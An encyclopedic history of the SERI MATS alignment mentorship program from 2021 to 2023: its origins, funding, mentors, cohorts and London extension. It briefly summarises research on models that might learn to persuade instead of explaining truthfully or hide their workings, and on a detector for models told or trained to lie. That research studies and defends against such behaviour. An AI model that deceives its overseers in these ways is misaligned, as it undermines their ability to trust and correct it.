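# SERI MATS in 2022 and Its Separation into the Independent MATS Program

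## The Stanford trial of 2021 and the groups behind it

SERI MATS was a training program that paired newcomers to AI alignment research with established researchers. MATS stood for ML (machine learning) Alignment Theory Scholars. The program began in late 2021 under the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), a group of Stanford faculty and students. Larger cohorts, based in Berkeley, California, followed from the summer of 2022. The program later dropped the Stanford name and became a separate nonprofit, MATS Research. Most of the record of its early years comes from its own staff, participants and funders.

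AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) describes the core task as making a system "try to do what we intend it to", and adds that a working method must also be cheap enough for a wide variety of developers to adopt. The task is hard because developers don't program a machine learning system's behavior directly. Training adjusts the system until its outputs score well, and it can score well for reasons its trainers didn't intend.

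Few people worked on AI alignment. *Why They're Worried* (2023), a study of experts who signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, quotes a 2023 estimate by TIME magazine of 80 to 120 full-time alignment researchers worldwide. The number in 2021 was probably lower. A field that small has few jobs and few people free to supervise a beginner. In 2021 a newcomer could take AGI Safety Fundamentals, a reading course with weekly discussions run by an effective altruism group in Cambridge, England, but moving from there to paid research largely depended on knowing someone.

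In their call for applicants for the following summer, *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022*, the program's organizers listed what they thought kept capable people away: a lack of contacts who could help them find a mentor, a lack of peers to discuss research with, money, and a low tolerance for risk. They called these "mundane barriers" and thought talent was not the main shortage. They had an interest in that diagnosis because their program offered mentors, peers and money.

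### SERI at Stanford

SERI grew out of "Preventing Human Extinction", an undergraduate course on nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and uncontrollable AI. Stephen Luby, a professor of medicine, taught it with Paul Edwards, who directed Stanford's program in Science, Technology and Society. About 100 students were taking it by its second year. In May 2020, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Existential Risk Initiative tackles global threats* (2020), Luby and Edwards launched SERI as co-leaders, in partnership with several Stanford centers and the local effective altruists. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence to work out how to do the most good and encourages students to choose careers on that basis. Luby told the paper that Open Philanthropy had approached him after the class attracted interest. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker that took the name Coefficient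 Giving in 2025, agreed to pay for 10 to 20 undergraduate summer projects, with a $7,500 stipend for each student.

AI had no special place in the first summer program. Kuhan Jeyapragasan, the student who helped run it, described applications on nuclear policy, bioengineering and especially climate change. Applicants also had to find a mentor before applying, which would have been the hardest part for a student who wanted to work on alignment.

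By the next year SERI was offering more activities. Founders Pledge's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*, a recommendation to donors, places SERI within Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation. It lists a conference in April 2021, several discussion groups (one of them an introduction to AI safety) and a ten-week summer fellowship that SERI hosted with researchers from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. One past project forecast how quickly AI capabilities might "take off". Founders Pledge thought SERI could become a pipeline of experts on existential risks, but warned that the effect would be slow and hard to measure. It relied partly on research by Open Philanthropy, which already funded SERI, so its endorsement was hardly independent.

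### BERI and the handling of money

SERI could receive large grants itself. Good Ventures' *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative* records an award of $1.5 million over two years in January 2021, on Open Philanthropy's recommendation, for student fellowships, research, speakers and faculty support. Since Stanford could accept the money, the reason for bringing in an outside charity was more likely difficulty in spending it.

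The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) exists to deal with that difficulty. It is a public charity, separate from both Stanford and SERI, that gives free help to university groups working on existential risks, meaning threats of human extinction or permanent collapse. Andrew Critch founded it in 2017 and Sawyer Bernath has run it since 2020, according to EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, an entry that Bernath last edited. In *Should there be a BERI for animal welfare or global poverty?*, Bernath, writing as sawyer (2022), gave examples of this help, some of which a university can provide itself, but slowly: hiring a research assistant at two days' notice, paying contractors abroad, paying for a monthly software subscription, and buying from a supplier that the university does not deal with.

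In January 2022, BERI asked 58 users across its 14 university collaborations how much difference this made, and 28 replied. They estimated that 35% of the projects BERI had helped would not have happened without it, and that another 54% would have gone ahead more slowly or with more effort on their part. These are guesses from people who received the service for free, and fewer than half of those asked replied, but they do show that the users saw university administration as a real obstacle.

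SERI's summer fellowship used this arrangement before MATS existed, with SERI supplying the program and BERI holding the money for stipends. In 2021 Open Philanthropy recommended $210,000 to BERI for the fellows' stipends. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* dates the award to May 2021, while a later Open Philanthropy grant page dates it to March. The later page also lists another $400,000 for the fellowship through BERI.

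A fiscal sponsor is a charity that receives money and employs staff for a project that has no charitable status of its own. Donors can give to the project as they would to any charity, and its organizers need not set up a legal entity first. MATS's *Financial Transparency* identifies BERI as the program's fiscal sponsor for the years before 2024. The 2021 trial suited this arrangement because it involved making small payments for a few weeks of part-time work to people the organizers had found through a course in another country.

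### The trial

Oliver Zhang and Victor Warlop organized the trial, and Evan Hubinger did all the mentoring. Hubinger was then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, and had co-authored *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper on how a trained system might come to pursue goals of its own. The three announced the program on 5 December 2021, when it had been running for six weeks. Their post, *ML Alignment Theory Program under Evan Hubinger*, is the main account of how it worked.

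Zhang and Warlop recruited participants without a public call for applicants. They asked the discussion leaders of the Cambridge course to recommend promising participants, then interviewed the people they recommended. Those selected spent ten hours a week for six weeks on a paid trial, working through a reading list that Hubinger had written. For the final task, each participant picked a piece of research from a selection Hubinger had made and wrote a new post that explained and extended it. The research was usually a post on the Alignment Forum, a website where alignment researchers publish. The organizers planned to publish 10 to 15 of the new posts between 7 and 17 December.

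Hubinger would use the posts to choose who went on to the next stage. Those participants would spend two months on original research, alone or in a team, on a problem from another of his lists. The organizers hoped to fund more work if the results were good. They asked readers to vote and comment on the posts, and invited researchers Hubinger knew to offer to mentor anyone whose writing they liked. Their stated aim was to help people move from finishing a reading group to a part-time or full-time job working on alignment.

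The word "theory" in the name was deliberate. In the discussion under the announcement, one of the organizers said they had no exact definition, but described it as reasoning about alignment from first principles, as opposed to running experiments. That choice also made a small trial practical, because sixty hours of reading and writing needs no computing budget and one experienced researcher can judge the result by reading it.

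### One of the posts

Ryan Kidd, a participant who would help run the next cohort, wrote about an idea from fellow alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Kidd's post, *Introduction to inaccessible information*, defines inaccessible information as, roughly, information that a model has but an outsider cannot reliably learn. For example, a model that is good at predicting what a woman called Alice will say next may have built a detailed picture of her thoughts to do so. Its trainers can compare the predictions with what Alice says, but they have nothing to compare the picture with. If they train the model to explain itself by rewarding explanations that persuade them, it may simply learn to be persuasive.

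Kidd then described ways this could happen. Telling people whatever convinces them may be a simpler rule for a model to learn than translating its own workings into words, and some training favors simple rules. A true explanation can also look wrong to a human judge. If a model predicts that Bob will turn down ice cream because he refuses it every third day, the judge may still prefer the explanation "Bob refuses ice cream on cold days." A model with goals of its own might hide its workings on purpose. A model might also use concepts that people lack. If it had worked out that exotic nanobots were making Alice cough, it might still answer that she was sick, because a human would say so.

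The post is mostly explanation up to this point. Kidd's own contribution was to argue that several proposals for building safe AI, such as inspecting neural networks with transparency tools, would probably need to solve some form of this problem first. He applied the same reasoning to a project MIRI had just announced, which would collect human-written explanations and use them to train an AI that narrates a fantasy game. He doubted that the explanations it learned to give would be true. A commenter replied that talk of inaccessible information always felt a little like cheating, because the examples name the information that is supposed to be inaccessible, and suggested starting with systems that represent what people care about.

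The post contains no experiment or proof, and Kidd left open whether alignment requires a general solution to the problem. As an entrance test, it was good evidence that he could absorb a scattered literature and connect its parts, but weaker evidence that he could find something new, which the two months of research were meant to test. Hubinger was also not a fully independent judge, since Kidd wrote the post under his direct guidance.

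### How many took part, and what it cost

Kidd later recalled on the podcast Into AI Safety that the pilot "ended up being five different individuals". The organizers' plan called for 10 to 15 posts, one from each participant, which implies a larger group. Perhaps five is the number who went on to the two-month research phase, and more people did the reading. Kidd described the two phases together, so it is unclear whether he was counting everyone who took part.

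As with the summer fellowship, the money came from Open Philanthropy through BERI. Open Philanthropy recommended three grants to BERI, totaling $195,000, to support BERI's work with SERI on MATS, which it described as a two-month program in which students would research alignment problems under a mentor's supervision. Open Philanthropy's page for the next round of funding, *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative SERI MATS Program*, dates this support to November 2021, after the six-week trial had started. The description better fits the research phase that followed the trial. The total comes to $39,000 each if it was all spent on five people, or between $13,000 and $20,000 each if it was spent on 10 to 15. In addition to stipends, the first group received office space and housing from the organizers, according to the 2022 call for applicants, which credits the space and housing with "promising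 results" in collaboration but does not describe those results.

### The numbering of cohorts

The trial and the two months of research after it count as the program's first iteration. The call for summer 2022 advertised the "second iteration", and Open Philanthropy funded a "second cohort" that summer. Later documents use the same count. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, a survey of former participants, dates the first four programs from Winter 2021–22 to Summer 2023, a period that includes four programs only if the Stanford trial is counted. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* covers the fifth program.

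MATS's *Summer 2022*, a page on the program's current website, calls that summer's cohort its "first full-scale program". An earlier pilot had a single mentor and no open applications. The collection of posts on the Alignment Forum uses the heading "Winter 2021" for the pilot, while the alumni survey uses "Winter 2021–22".

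## Summer 2022: the first full cohort in Berkeley

On 27 April 2022, Ryan Kidd, Victor Warlop and Oliver Zhang used *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* to invite applications for a second round of the program. This time anyone could apply. Six researchers had agreed to mentor, and the organizers planned to bring successful applicants to Berkeley for the summer.

SERI MATS looked for applicants who strongly wanted a career in alignment, had done technical research in a subject such as mathematics or neuroscience, and knew the field about as well as someone who had finished AGI Safety Fundamentals. Each mentor wrote questions that would be enough to identify people they would be happy to supervise. People could apply to several mentors but had to answer each one's questions separately.

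Successful applicants would spend four weeks, from 6 June to 1 July, reading about a research agenda online and discussing it, for about 10 hours a week. They would then do a two-week "research sprint" with a mentor, from 4 to 15 July, to test whether the two were a good fit. If that went well, they would do eight weeks of intensive research in Berkeley, from 25 July to 16 September. MATS now says the online part lasted five weeks, which matches neither the planned four weeks of reading nor the six weeks including the sprint, so perhaps the organizers shortened the plan.

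The timetable was tight for applicants. The organizers moved the deadline from 15 to 22 May but still meant to announce results by 27 May, ten days before the reading began. One applicant commented under the announcement that they had heard nothing by the end of that day, and later added that an acceptance letter had arrived. Even for those accepted, a place in Berkeley depended on the sprint. One reader pointed out that this was odd for organizers who had named low tolerance for risk as a barrier. The reader suggested two or three shorter sprints with different mentors, much as some doctoral students rotate between laboratories, so that a scholar would not lose the summer because of one poor match.

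### Many agendas, few mentors

The organizers also published their theory of change, an account of how the program would do good. They thought alignment research was "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that researchers had not yet settled on the right questions or methods. They therefore wanted to support many agendas to "decorrelate failure". Suppose that six agendas each have a 5% chance of success. If their chances are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. If all six depend on the same assumption and so succeed or fail together, the chance is still 5%.

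So the benefit depends on how different the agendas are and on whether one success is enough. The organizers could only offer the agendas of researchers who had time to mentor. They also preferred scholars to work on a mentor's agenda for the first few months, so admitting more scholars would not immediately add more agendas. More variety would have to come later, from scholars who developed their own ideas and mentored others.

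The organizers believed that one-to-one work with a mentor was the best and quickest way to learn alignment theory, and that mentors' time limited the program. They let mentors shape the program to their preferences and leave at any time. They also hoped scholars would make up for some of that time by working as research assistants. Because mentors were scarce, the organizers' rule for selection was "We'd rather risk rejecting a strong participant than admitting a weak participant."

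Whether that rule makes sense depends on how bad each mistake is. Suppose a strong scholar produces a benefit V and a weak one does harm C by wasting mentors' time. Admitting an applicant who has probability p of being strong is worthwhile if pV is greater than (1 − p)C, or p is greater than C/(V + C). If a weak scholar does three times as much harm as a strong one does good, the organizers should admit only people they are at least 75% sure of. But if a strong scholar does nine times as much good as a weak one does harm, 10% is enough, and the rule should be reversed. Research careers vary enormously in value, and a field with perhaps a hundred full-time researchers could gain a great deal from one exceptional newcomer. The organizers' rule is easier to defend as a way of keeping mentors, who might not have come back after a summer with unsuitable scholars.

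The program usually seems to have had more good applicants than places, so the organizers could take the best, and turning one strong person away made room for another. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) wrote in *April 2023*, a report on grants by the Long-Term Future Fund, that the program had generally received many more qualified applicants than it could take. (This Zhang is Linchuan Zhang, a manager of the fund.) The rule therefore matters mainly when the organizers are deciding whether to leave a place empty.

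Much of the harm from strict selection fell on rejected applicants, who had few other ways into the field. Bergal and colleagues recalled that some junior researchers found mentors by cold email. Strict selection also conflicted with the organizers' belief that many capable people lacked contacts more than talent. Questions written by a mentor probably favor people who already know that mentor's work. Mentors would notice a weak scholar within weeks, but the program had no easy way to learn from rejecting strong applicants, because mentors might never hear of them again.

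### Seven mentors and 31 scholars

The six mentors in the announcement were Alex Gray, Beth Barnes, Evan Hubinger, John Wentworth, Leo Gao and Stuart Armstrong. Bergal and colleagues also list Mark Xu, which matches MATS's final count of seven mentors and 31 scholars. The mentors' organizations included OpenAI, MIRI (Hubinger's employer), the Alignment Research Center, the open-source research group EleutherAI and the startup Aligned AI.

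Each mentor had more than four scholars on average, a lot for a program built on one-to-one work. The scholars also had less help from staff than later cohorts did. According to *How MATS addresses mass movement building concerns*, a later defense of the program's approach, the staff who helped scholars individually with planning and research problems started only in the winter. They were there partly to give scholars someone to talk to who was not evaluating them. Summer scholars who were stuck had to tell their mentor, whose opinion could decide whether their funding continued after September.

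### The organizers

Kidd had come to alignment from physics. He completed a doctorate at the University of Queensland and then, according to his biography on the MATS website, did independent alignment research for SERI. Within months of writing his trial post for Hubinger, he was helping to choose the next group of scholars.

By autumn the team had changed. Zhang's name was no longer on the call for the winter cohort, *SERI MATS Program* (Kidd, Warlop and Smith, 2022), published on 8 October. Christian Smith had studied particle physics and pedagogy at Stanford, done research at CERN, the European physics laboratory, and worked in operations at several organizations. His experience suited a program that now had to house and feed a cohort as well as teach it. Warlop left some time after the October call. Neither Kidd nor Smith had organized the trial, but both now have the title of co-founder,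 Kidd as chief executive and Smith as chief operating officer.

The early organizers earned little from the program. Bergal and colleagues list a $3,600 payment to Zhang in February 2022 for running the mentorship program with Hubinger. In June the Long-Term Future Fund awarded $27,000 to Warlop and Piers de Raveschoot for managing "1.0 and 2.0", the first two rounds. The fund called this grant retroactive, although the second round had just begun.

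### Stipends and grants

Scholars would receive $6,000 for finishing the reading and the sprint, and $16,000 at the end of the program. The organizers also promised to cover all expenses, including housing, office space and events with other alignment researchers in the area. This removed most of the financial risk of spending a summer on alignment for students and people between jobs, but only if they got past the sprint.

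The April announcement did not name the source of the stipends. In October, Kidd and colleagues told winter applicants that "SERI itself cannot provide any funding" and that the Long-Term Future Fund would pay the same two amounts. The fund, part of the effective altruist grantmaker EA Funds, uses donations to make grants aimed at improving the long-term future. In June, it had already awarded $316,000 for the summer program, with Warlop as the applicant.

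Full stipends for 31 scholars come to $682,000, and the $316,000 grant would have covered only 14 of them. The rest most likely came from Open Philanthropy, which recommended three grants totaling $1,008,127 to BERI for its work with SERI on the second cohort. That was about five times what it had given for the trial. Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI MATS Program (2022)* dates this support to April 2022. Open Philanthropy updated the amount in January 2023, months after the scholars had finished in Berkeley, so the total may include later work by some of them. Together the two funders gave about $1.32 million, or roughly $43,000 per scholar.

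The Long-Term Future Fund's support for the program was not independent of Open Philanthropy's. Open Philanthropy provided about 45% of the fund's money in 2022, and Asya Bergal, who first evaluated the fund's grant to the program, worked at Open Philanthropy.

Caleb Parikh explained the grant in the fund's 2023 report, when he could already see some of the results. He thought the program had substantially increased the number of mentorship places in alignment and was probably much better than most organizations would be at running a small internship program for the first time. He was puzzled that more organizations didn't run larger internships. He also saw a drawback in that MATS scholars lack the natural next step of an intern, who may move into a job with a manager.

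Many scholars went back to the same fund instead. In September and October 2022 it awarded Nicky Pochinkov $50,000 and Jeremy Gillen $40,000 for six months of research each, and David Udell $100,000 for a year. These grants kept people in the field, but they would still need to find employers later.

### An extension in the autumn

The summer's first public work was much like the trial's. Four posts linking to the program's announcement appeared on 18 July, the Monday after the sprint. One was "A distillation of Evan Hubinger's training stories (for SERI MATS)"; a distillation explains someone else's research more clearly.

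MATS's page for the summer cohort displays two results and dates them to 2026, but both appeared in February 2023, after the summer. The first is *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023), in which Bilal Chughtai thanks "the SERI MATS 2.1 program" for supporting him throughout the project. The ".1" may mark an extension, as it seems to in the "MATS 9.1 extension program" that produced *Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory* (2026). If so, "2.1" was the extension of the second cohort, when selected scholars continued their research with further funding.

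This would also explain why MATS's *Dane Sherburn*, a short profile of a former scholar, refers to an "Autumn 2022 Cohort." The autumn cohort was most likely the extension under another name, since the profile appears above a description of the summer cohort and the program counts no cohort between summer and winter. Sherburn worked under William Saunders of OpenAI and tied for first place at a workshop with a poster on training models to criticize their own reasoning in arithmetic. Neither Saunders nor Neel Nanda, who supervised Chughtai, was among the seven summer mentors, so the extension seems to have brought in new ones.

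### How networks combine reorderings

Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Nanda wanted to know whether different neural networks learn the same solution to the same problem, which researchers in mechanistic interpretability call universality. These researchers try to work out the algorithms inside trained networks. They often study small networks and hope their findings will hold for large ones, which depends on universality.

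The team trained small networks to combine elements of a mathematical group. One example is the set of 120 ways to reorder five objects. Doing reordering b and then reordering a gives a third reordering, ab, and the network must learn to name it. They found that the networks do this with matrices, in three steps:

1. The network turns a and b into matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b). The matrices come from what mathematicians call a representation, which guarantees that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab).
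2. It multiplies them to get ρ(ab).
3. For every possible answer c, it computes the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(abc⁻¹), where c⁻¹ undoes c. The trace is largest when abc⁻¹ changes nothing, which is the case when c = ab. The correct answer therefore gets the highest score.

In the network they studied most closely, two representations explained 84.8% of the variation in the scores. One tracks only whether a reordering takes an even or odd number of swaps, and the other uses four-by-four matrices. Removing the remaining 15% did not affect performance. When the team removed the part of the network that held the four-by-four matrix for ab, the error rose from almost zero to worse than random guessing, which is strong evidence that the network used that matrix and didn't just contain a pattern that matched it.

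They then trained networks of two designs on seven groups. All used the same general algorithm, but networks with the same design and training data often learned different representations, and different numbers of them. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that universality holds only in a weak form, and that reverse-engineering one network is not enough to know in detail how another works. They did not test large models or practical tasks.

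The project owed a lot to the kind of contact the organizers hoped to create in Berkeley. It began with a conversation at a party, and one of the people there, Sam Marks, supplied the core idea for the algorithm. Nanda completed it, and Chughtai ran all the experiments and wrote the paper.

### SolidGoldMagikarp

The other result on the summer page came from the winter cohort. *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023) described two months of work at SERI MATS, and *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023) dated the work behind both posts to January 2023, when the winter scholars were in Berkeley. Jessica Rumbelow's tie with Sherburn shows that she had been in the program since at least the autumn.

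Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins were looking for prompts that would make a language model produce a chosen word. Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and store each token as a long list of numbers that can be treated as a position in space. Tokens with related meanings tend to be close together. Rumbelow and Watkins sorted the tokens into clusters and looked up the one nearest the center of each. They expected to find a typical member of the cluster, but the same few strange strings kept appearing, including "SolidGoldMagikarp". Many of these strings were unusually close to the center of the entire vocabulary.

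When they asked ChatGPT to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute". GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, responded to such strings with evasions, unrelated words and sometimes insults ("You're a jerk"). Some answers changed between attempts even at a setting that should always give the same output.

To see how common this was, they asked the GPT-3 model to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary. They gave ChatGPT the few thousand that failed, which left 374. Of these, 241 were mostly fragments that ChatGPT completed, such as "ysics" to "physics". They classed the other 133 or so as "truly weird".

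They proposed that OpenAI had built the vocabulary from raw web text, including what looked like online shop code and gaming logs, but had trained the models on a more carefully selected collection. A string could then have its own token but hardly ever appear in training, so the model would never learn what to do with it. They called this a partial explanation and admitted they had no good argument for why the tokens sat near the center. The basic idea has held up well, and other researchers have since built automated tools that find undertrained tokens in many models.

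By 14 February 2023, ChatGPT appeared to have been patched. The next month, the Long-Term Future Fund awarded Rumbelow $195,000 to start Leap Laboratories, an interpretability research organization, mainly because of this work.

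## Winter 2022–23: more mentors, a London extension and objections to growth

MATS counts 58 scholars and 17 mentors in the winter 2022–23 cohort, which found SolidGoldMagikarp, up from 31 scholars and seven mentors in the summer. The organizers opened applications on 24 September 2022, eight days after the summer scholars were due to finish in Berkeley, and planned to send decisions on 2 November, five days before online training began.

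*SERI MATS Program*, the October call for applicants, described a planned six weeks of training at 10 to 20 hours a week, or 60 to 120 hours in total, compared with about 40 hours of reading in the summer. Selected scholars would then work full time in Berkeley from 3 January to 24 February 2023. Applicants could now propose their own research agenda instead of joining a mentor's, though the organizers warned that this route would probably be more selective.

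### Seventeen mentors

Of the summer's mentors, only Stuart Armstrong, Beth Barnes, Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth were on the October list. The 17 people on the list can be roughly grouped by the work they were known for at the time, though the organizers did not group them.

| Main question | Mentors named in October 2022 |
|---|---|
| What is a goal-directed agent, and how could people specify what it should want? | Armstrong, Rebecca Gorman, Vivek Hebbar, Vanessa Kosoy, Nate Soares, Wentworth |
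| How does training give a network its goals, including ones it might hide? | Hubinger, Victoria Krakovna, Richard Ngo, Quintin Pope, Alex Turner |
| What can language models do, and are they honest and ethical? | Barnes, Owain Evans, Dan Hendrycks |
| How will several AI systems and people deal with one another? | Jesse Clifton, Andrew Critch |
| What algorithms do trained networks contain? | Neel Nanda |

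This list was much more varied than the summer's, but it included fewer than 17 independent agendas. Armstrong and Gorman had co-founded Aligned AI, Soares and Hebbar were both at MIRI, and Turner and Pope shared a theory of how networks acquire values.

Hebbar was himself a former scholar, and had become a mentor within a year of the first trial.

The mentor list changed before January. *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* names Lee Sharkey, an interpretability researcher, among the mentors returning from the winter, but he was not on the October list. The final count was also 17, so at least one mentor named in October probably dropped out.

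### Steering models and catching lies

Much of the work that MATS now displays for this cohort is experimental, although the "T" in its name still stood for "theory". (The display also includes some papers by scholars from other cohorts.)

Turner's group studied a network that had learned to solve mazes. They found eleven channels in it that tracked the location of its goal, and they could partly control where the network went by editing those channels. The network also had other goals that depended on the situation, and it stored information about them in several places, which limited the group's control.

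Turner, Lisa Thiergart, David Udell, Ulisse Mini and others then tried something similar on language models. They ran a model on the words "Love" and "Hate", recorded its internal activity for each, and subtracted the "Hate" record from the "Love" record. Adding the difference to the model's activity while it processed a new prompt made its output more positive. The method needs only one pair of prompts and no retraining.

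Lorenzo Pacchiardi, Alex Chan and Ilan Moscovitz worked with Evans and others on a lie detector that does not look inside the model. After a suspected lie, the detector puts a fixed set of unrelated yes-or-no questions to the model and feeds the answers to a simple statistical classifier. The team trained the classifier on GPT-3.5, which they had told to lie about facts, but it also worked on other models, on models trained to lie, and on lies in situations such as sales. In the main experiments the researchers had caused the lying, so the results are weaker evidence about models that lie without being told or trained to.

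### Scholar Support

A mentor would meet each scholar for an hour or two a week. In October the organizers promised extra help from "Technical Generalist staff", who would work as teaching assistants. By the winter this had become Scholar Support, a team that coached scholars individually.

Coaches helped scholars choose between projects, plan their time, think about careers and work out what to ask their mentors. They also heard about problems that scholars might hide from a mentor who was evaluating them. In a short December 2022 essay, *Air-gapping evaluation and support*, Kidd argued that different people should evaluate and help, with a publicly stated limit on what they could tell each other. He cited the community health team at the Centre for Effective Altruism as a model of confidential support, but a commenter replied that the team did not keep the two roles separate.

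The earliest detailed figures come from the following summer, when Rocket and colleagues reported on five coaches and 60 scholars. Forty-nine scholars used the service at least once, for 160 hours in total, or about four hours of meetings a week for each coach. Ten scholars used half of those hours.

When MATS asked how much of this help a mentor with enough time could have given, 35% of users answered little or none, 50% some and 15% nearly all. MATS also asked users how large a grant would have been worth as much to them as the coaching. Scholar Support seems to have mattered a great deal to a few users and modestly to most. The average answer was $3,705 and the median was $750. One scholar answered $40,000, which accounts for more than a third of the average if about 30 people replied, as the figures for a similar question imply.

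### How much the program grew

| | Summer 2022 | Winter 2022–23 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scholars | 31 | 58 | +87% |
| Mentors | 7 | 17 | +143% |
| Scholars per mentor | 4.4 | 3.4 | −23% |
| Open Philanthropy's main grants | $1,008,127 | $3,585,268 | +256% |

Mentors' time was the program's main limit, so the fall in scholars per mentor matters more than the growth in the number of scholars. At one to two hours per scholar each week, an average mentor would have spent 3.4 to 6.8 hours a week in individual meetings, compared with 4.4 to 8.9 hours at the summer's ratio. These are averages; some mentors took several scholars, while others took one or two.

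For the winter, Open Philanthropy recommended $2,047,268 to BERI, the program's fiscal sponsor. Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support — SERI MATS Program* (2022) records another $1,538,000 in three grants to AI Safety Support, a charity that helped people start working in AI safety.

These grants come to about $61,800 per scholar for the winter and $32,500 for the summer. The difference doesn't show that the cost per scholar nearly doubled, because the recipient may spend part of a grant later or on staff who also prepare the next cohort. Scholars also stayed for different lengths of time, so one who left in February cost much less than one who continued for another four months. Nor did these grants cover the whole program. The Long-Term Future Fund paid for stipends, which would have totaled $1.28 million if all 58 scholars received the full $22,000, and the London office had its own grants.

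### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

In October the organizers told applicants that after the program they could look for a job, continue in academia, or apply to the Long-Term Future Fund or the FTX Future Fund for money to do independent research. The FTX Future Fund gave away money from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, which went bankrupt on 11 November 2022, four days after the winter training began.

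The program did not depend on this money, and Open Philanthropy's grants to AI Safety Support date from the same month. There is no sign that any scholar lost a stipend or a grant. But scholars who wanted to work independently after February had one fewer large funder to apply to and probably faced more competition for grants from the others. According to Rocket and colleagues, a shortage of funding also limited the number of places in summer 2023, when the cohort grew only from 58 to 60. They did not blame FTX, though its collapse probably contributed.

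### London

The October call mentioned possible two-month extensions in Berkeley or London. London had a practical advantage for scholars from abroad because those who entered the United States on a visa waiver could stay for only 90 days. Someone who arrived on 3 January had to leave in early April.

The London host was Conjecture, a for-profit alignment company that Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded in late 2021. Open Philanthropy's *Conjecture — SERI MATS Program in London* (2022) describes an October 2022 grant of $457,380 for office space and operations, to support scholars whose cohort had started in Berkeley. The summer cohort had just finished in Berkeley and the winter cohort had not begun, so the grant most likely paid for the summer scholars' autumn extension.

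The winter scholars' extension came in the spring. Open Philanthropy's *Conjecture — SERI MATS (2023)* (2023) records $245,000 in April for a London extension of the third cohort. By May, Kidd was describing the extension as four months long. It is unclear how many winter scholars went to London. Rocket and colleagues reported that 33 of the next cohort's 60 scholars applied for an extension and that MATS accepted 25, of whom 16 worked in London, seven worked remotely and two stayed in Berkeley.

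In June 2023 two anonymous critics published a long attack on Conjecture. They thought its research was poor, it had grown too fast and its leaders had misrepresented the company to outsiders. They worried that working with MATS made Conjecture look respectable, and that newcomers who didn't know its history might think too well of it, but they did not object to how it looked after the MATS scholars. They called Conjecture the program's fiscal sponsor in London, although fiscal sponsors are normally charities and Open Philanthropy mentioned only office space and operations. Conjecture called the criticism a hit piece and declined to answer it point by point.

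This criticism was reasonable, because a company that wants to hire alignment researchers gains from having several of them in its office for months, especially when they are looking for their next job.

The arrangement ended soon afterward, in September 2023, when the extension moved to the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a new shared office for AI safety groups. In *Announcing the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA)*, Fox, Brozowski and colleagues listed program leaders Kidd and Christian Smith in the team that ran the office. Former scholars Jessica Rumbelow and Marius Hobbhahn were among its advisers. The move came three months after the criticism of Conjecture, but the timing alone does not show that the criticism caused it.

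LISA outlasted the arrangement with Conjecture by years. It became a registered charity, and Good Ventures' *London Initiative for Safe AI — General Support (2025)* records a grant of about $1.65 million. The extension kept growing, from 26 scholars to 36 in spring 2024, according to *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective*.

### Were there enough jobs?

By spring 2023, some people in the field thought programs like MATS were growing the field too quickly. They worried that there would not be enough jobs, that some newcomers would end up making AI more powerful, and that beginners would adopt their mentors' opinions without examining them. Kidd replied in May 2023 in *How MATS addresses mass movement building concerns*, calling all three worries real and important.

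He replied that alumni were creating some jobs themselves. Three had started teams or organizations: Hebbar's group at MIRI, Rumbelow's Leap Laboratories and Hobbhahn's Apollo Research. He expected growing interest in AI to bring in more employers and funders. He also thought that two months was sometimes too short to identify a promising researcher. In his view, a scholar who returned to academia or industry was still a success if they did more alignment work or gained skills useful for it later.

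Hobbhahn was a winter scholar under Hubinger. He runs Apollo Research, which tests advanced AI models for dangerous behavior such as deception. In a statement on MATS's home page, he writes that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". He explains that founders need to know and trust one another, and that the program let them see how others worked before committing.

Jesse Hoogland, another of Hubinger's winter scholars, stayed for the extension. He became interested in how networks change during training and helped organize two conferences on the subject. One was about singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that can help explain how neural networks learn. The conferences led to developmental interpretability, a research agenda of finding the points in training when new structures form inside a network. He now directs Timaeus, an organization that works on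 this agenda.

MATS chose these two statements to advertise itself, but Hobbhahn's explanation is specific and believable. Both organizations also created new research jobs.

In 2024, MATS surveyed people from its first four programs for *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, and 72 of roughly 157 alumni (46%) replied. Of these, 49% were working or interning on alignment or on methods of controlling AI, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently, for a total of 78%, or about 56 people. The true share among all alumni could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the others worked on alignment, to 90%, if all of them did. It was probably below 78%, because people with good news are more likely to reply. MATS did not publish separate results for the winter cohort.

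The 29% working independently are hard to interpret because some preferred it and others could not find an employer. One respondent had been applying for AI safety positions for years and found short-term grants too stressful. Fox and colleagues, including Kidd and Smith, wrote in early 2024 that many strong scholars still struggled to find jobs at existing organizations. The critics were therefore at least partly right about the job market the winter scholars entered.

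The program later told applicants in *Apply to MATS 9.0* that 80% of those who graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security, and that 10% had co-founded active start-ups in the field. These figures come from recruitment material and do not separate out the winter scholars. A later MATS survey drew 123 replies, but its analysts warned that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to answer. Their breakdown starts with the summer 2023 cohort, so it leaves out the winter scholars.

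### Did scholars end up making AI more powerful?

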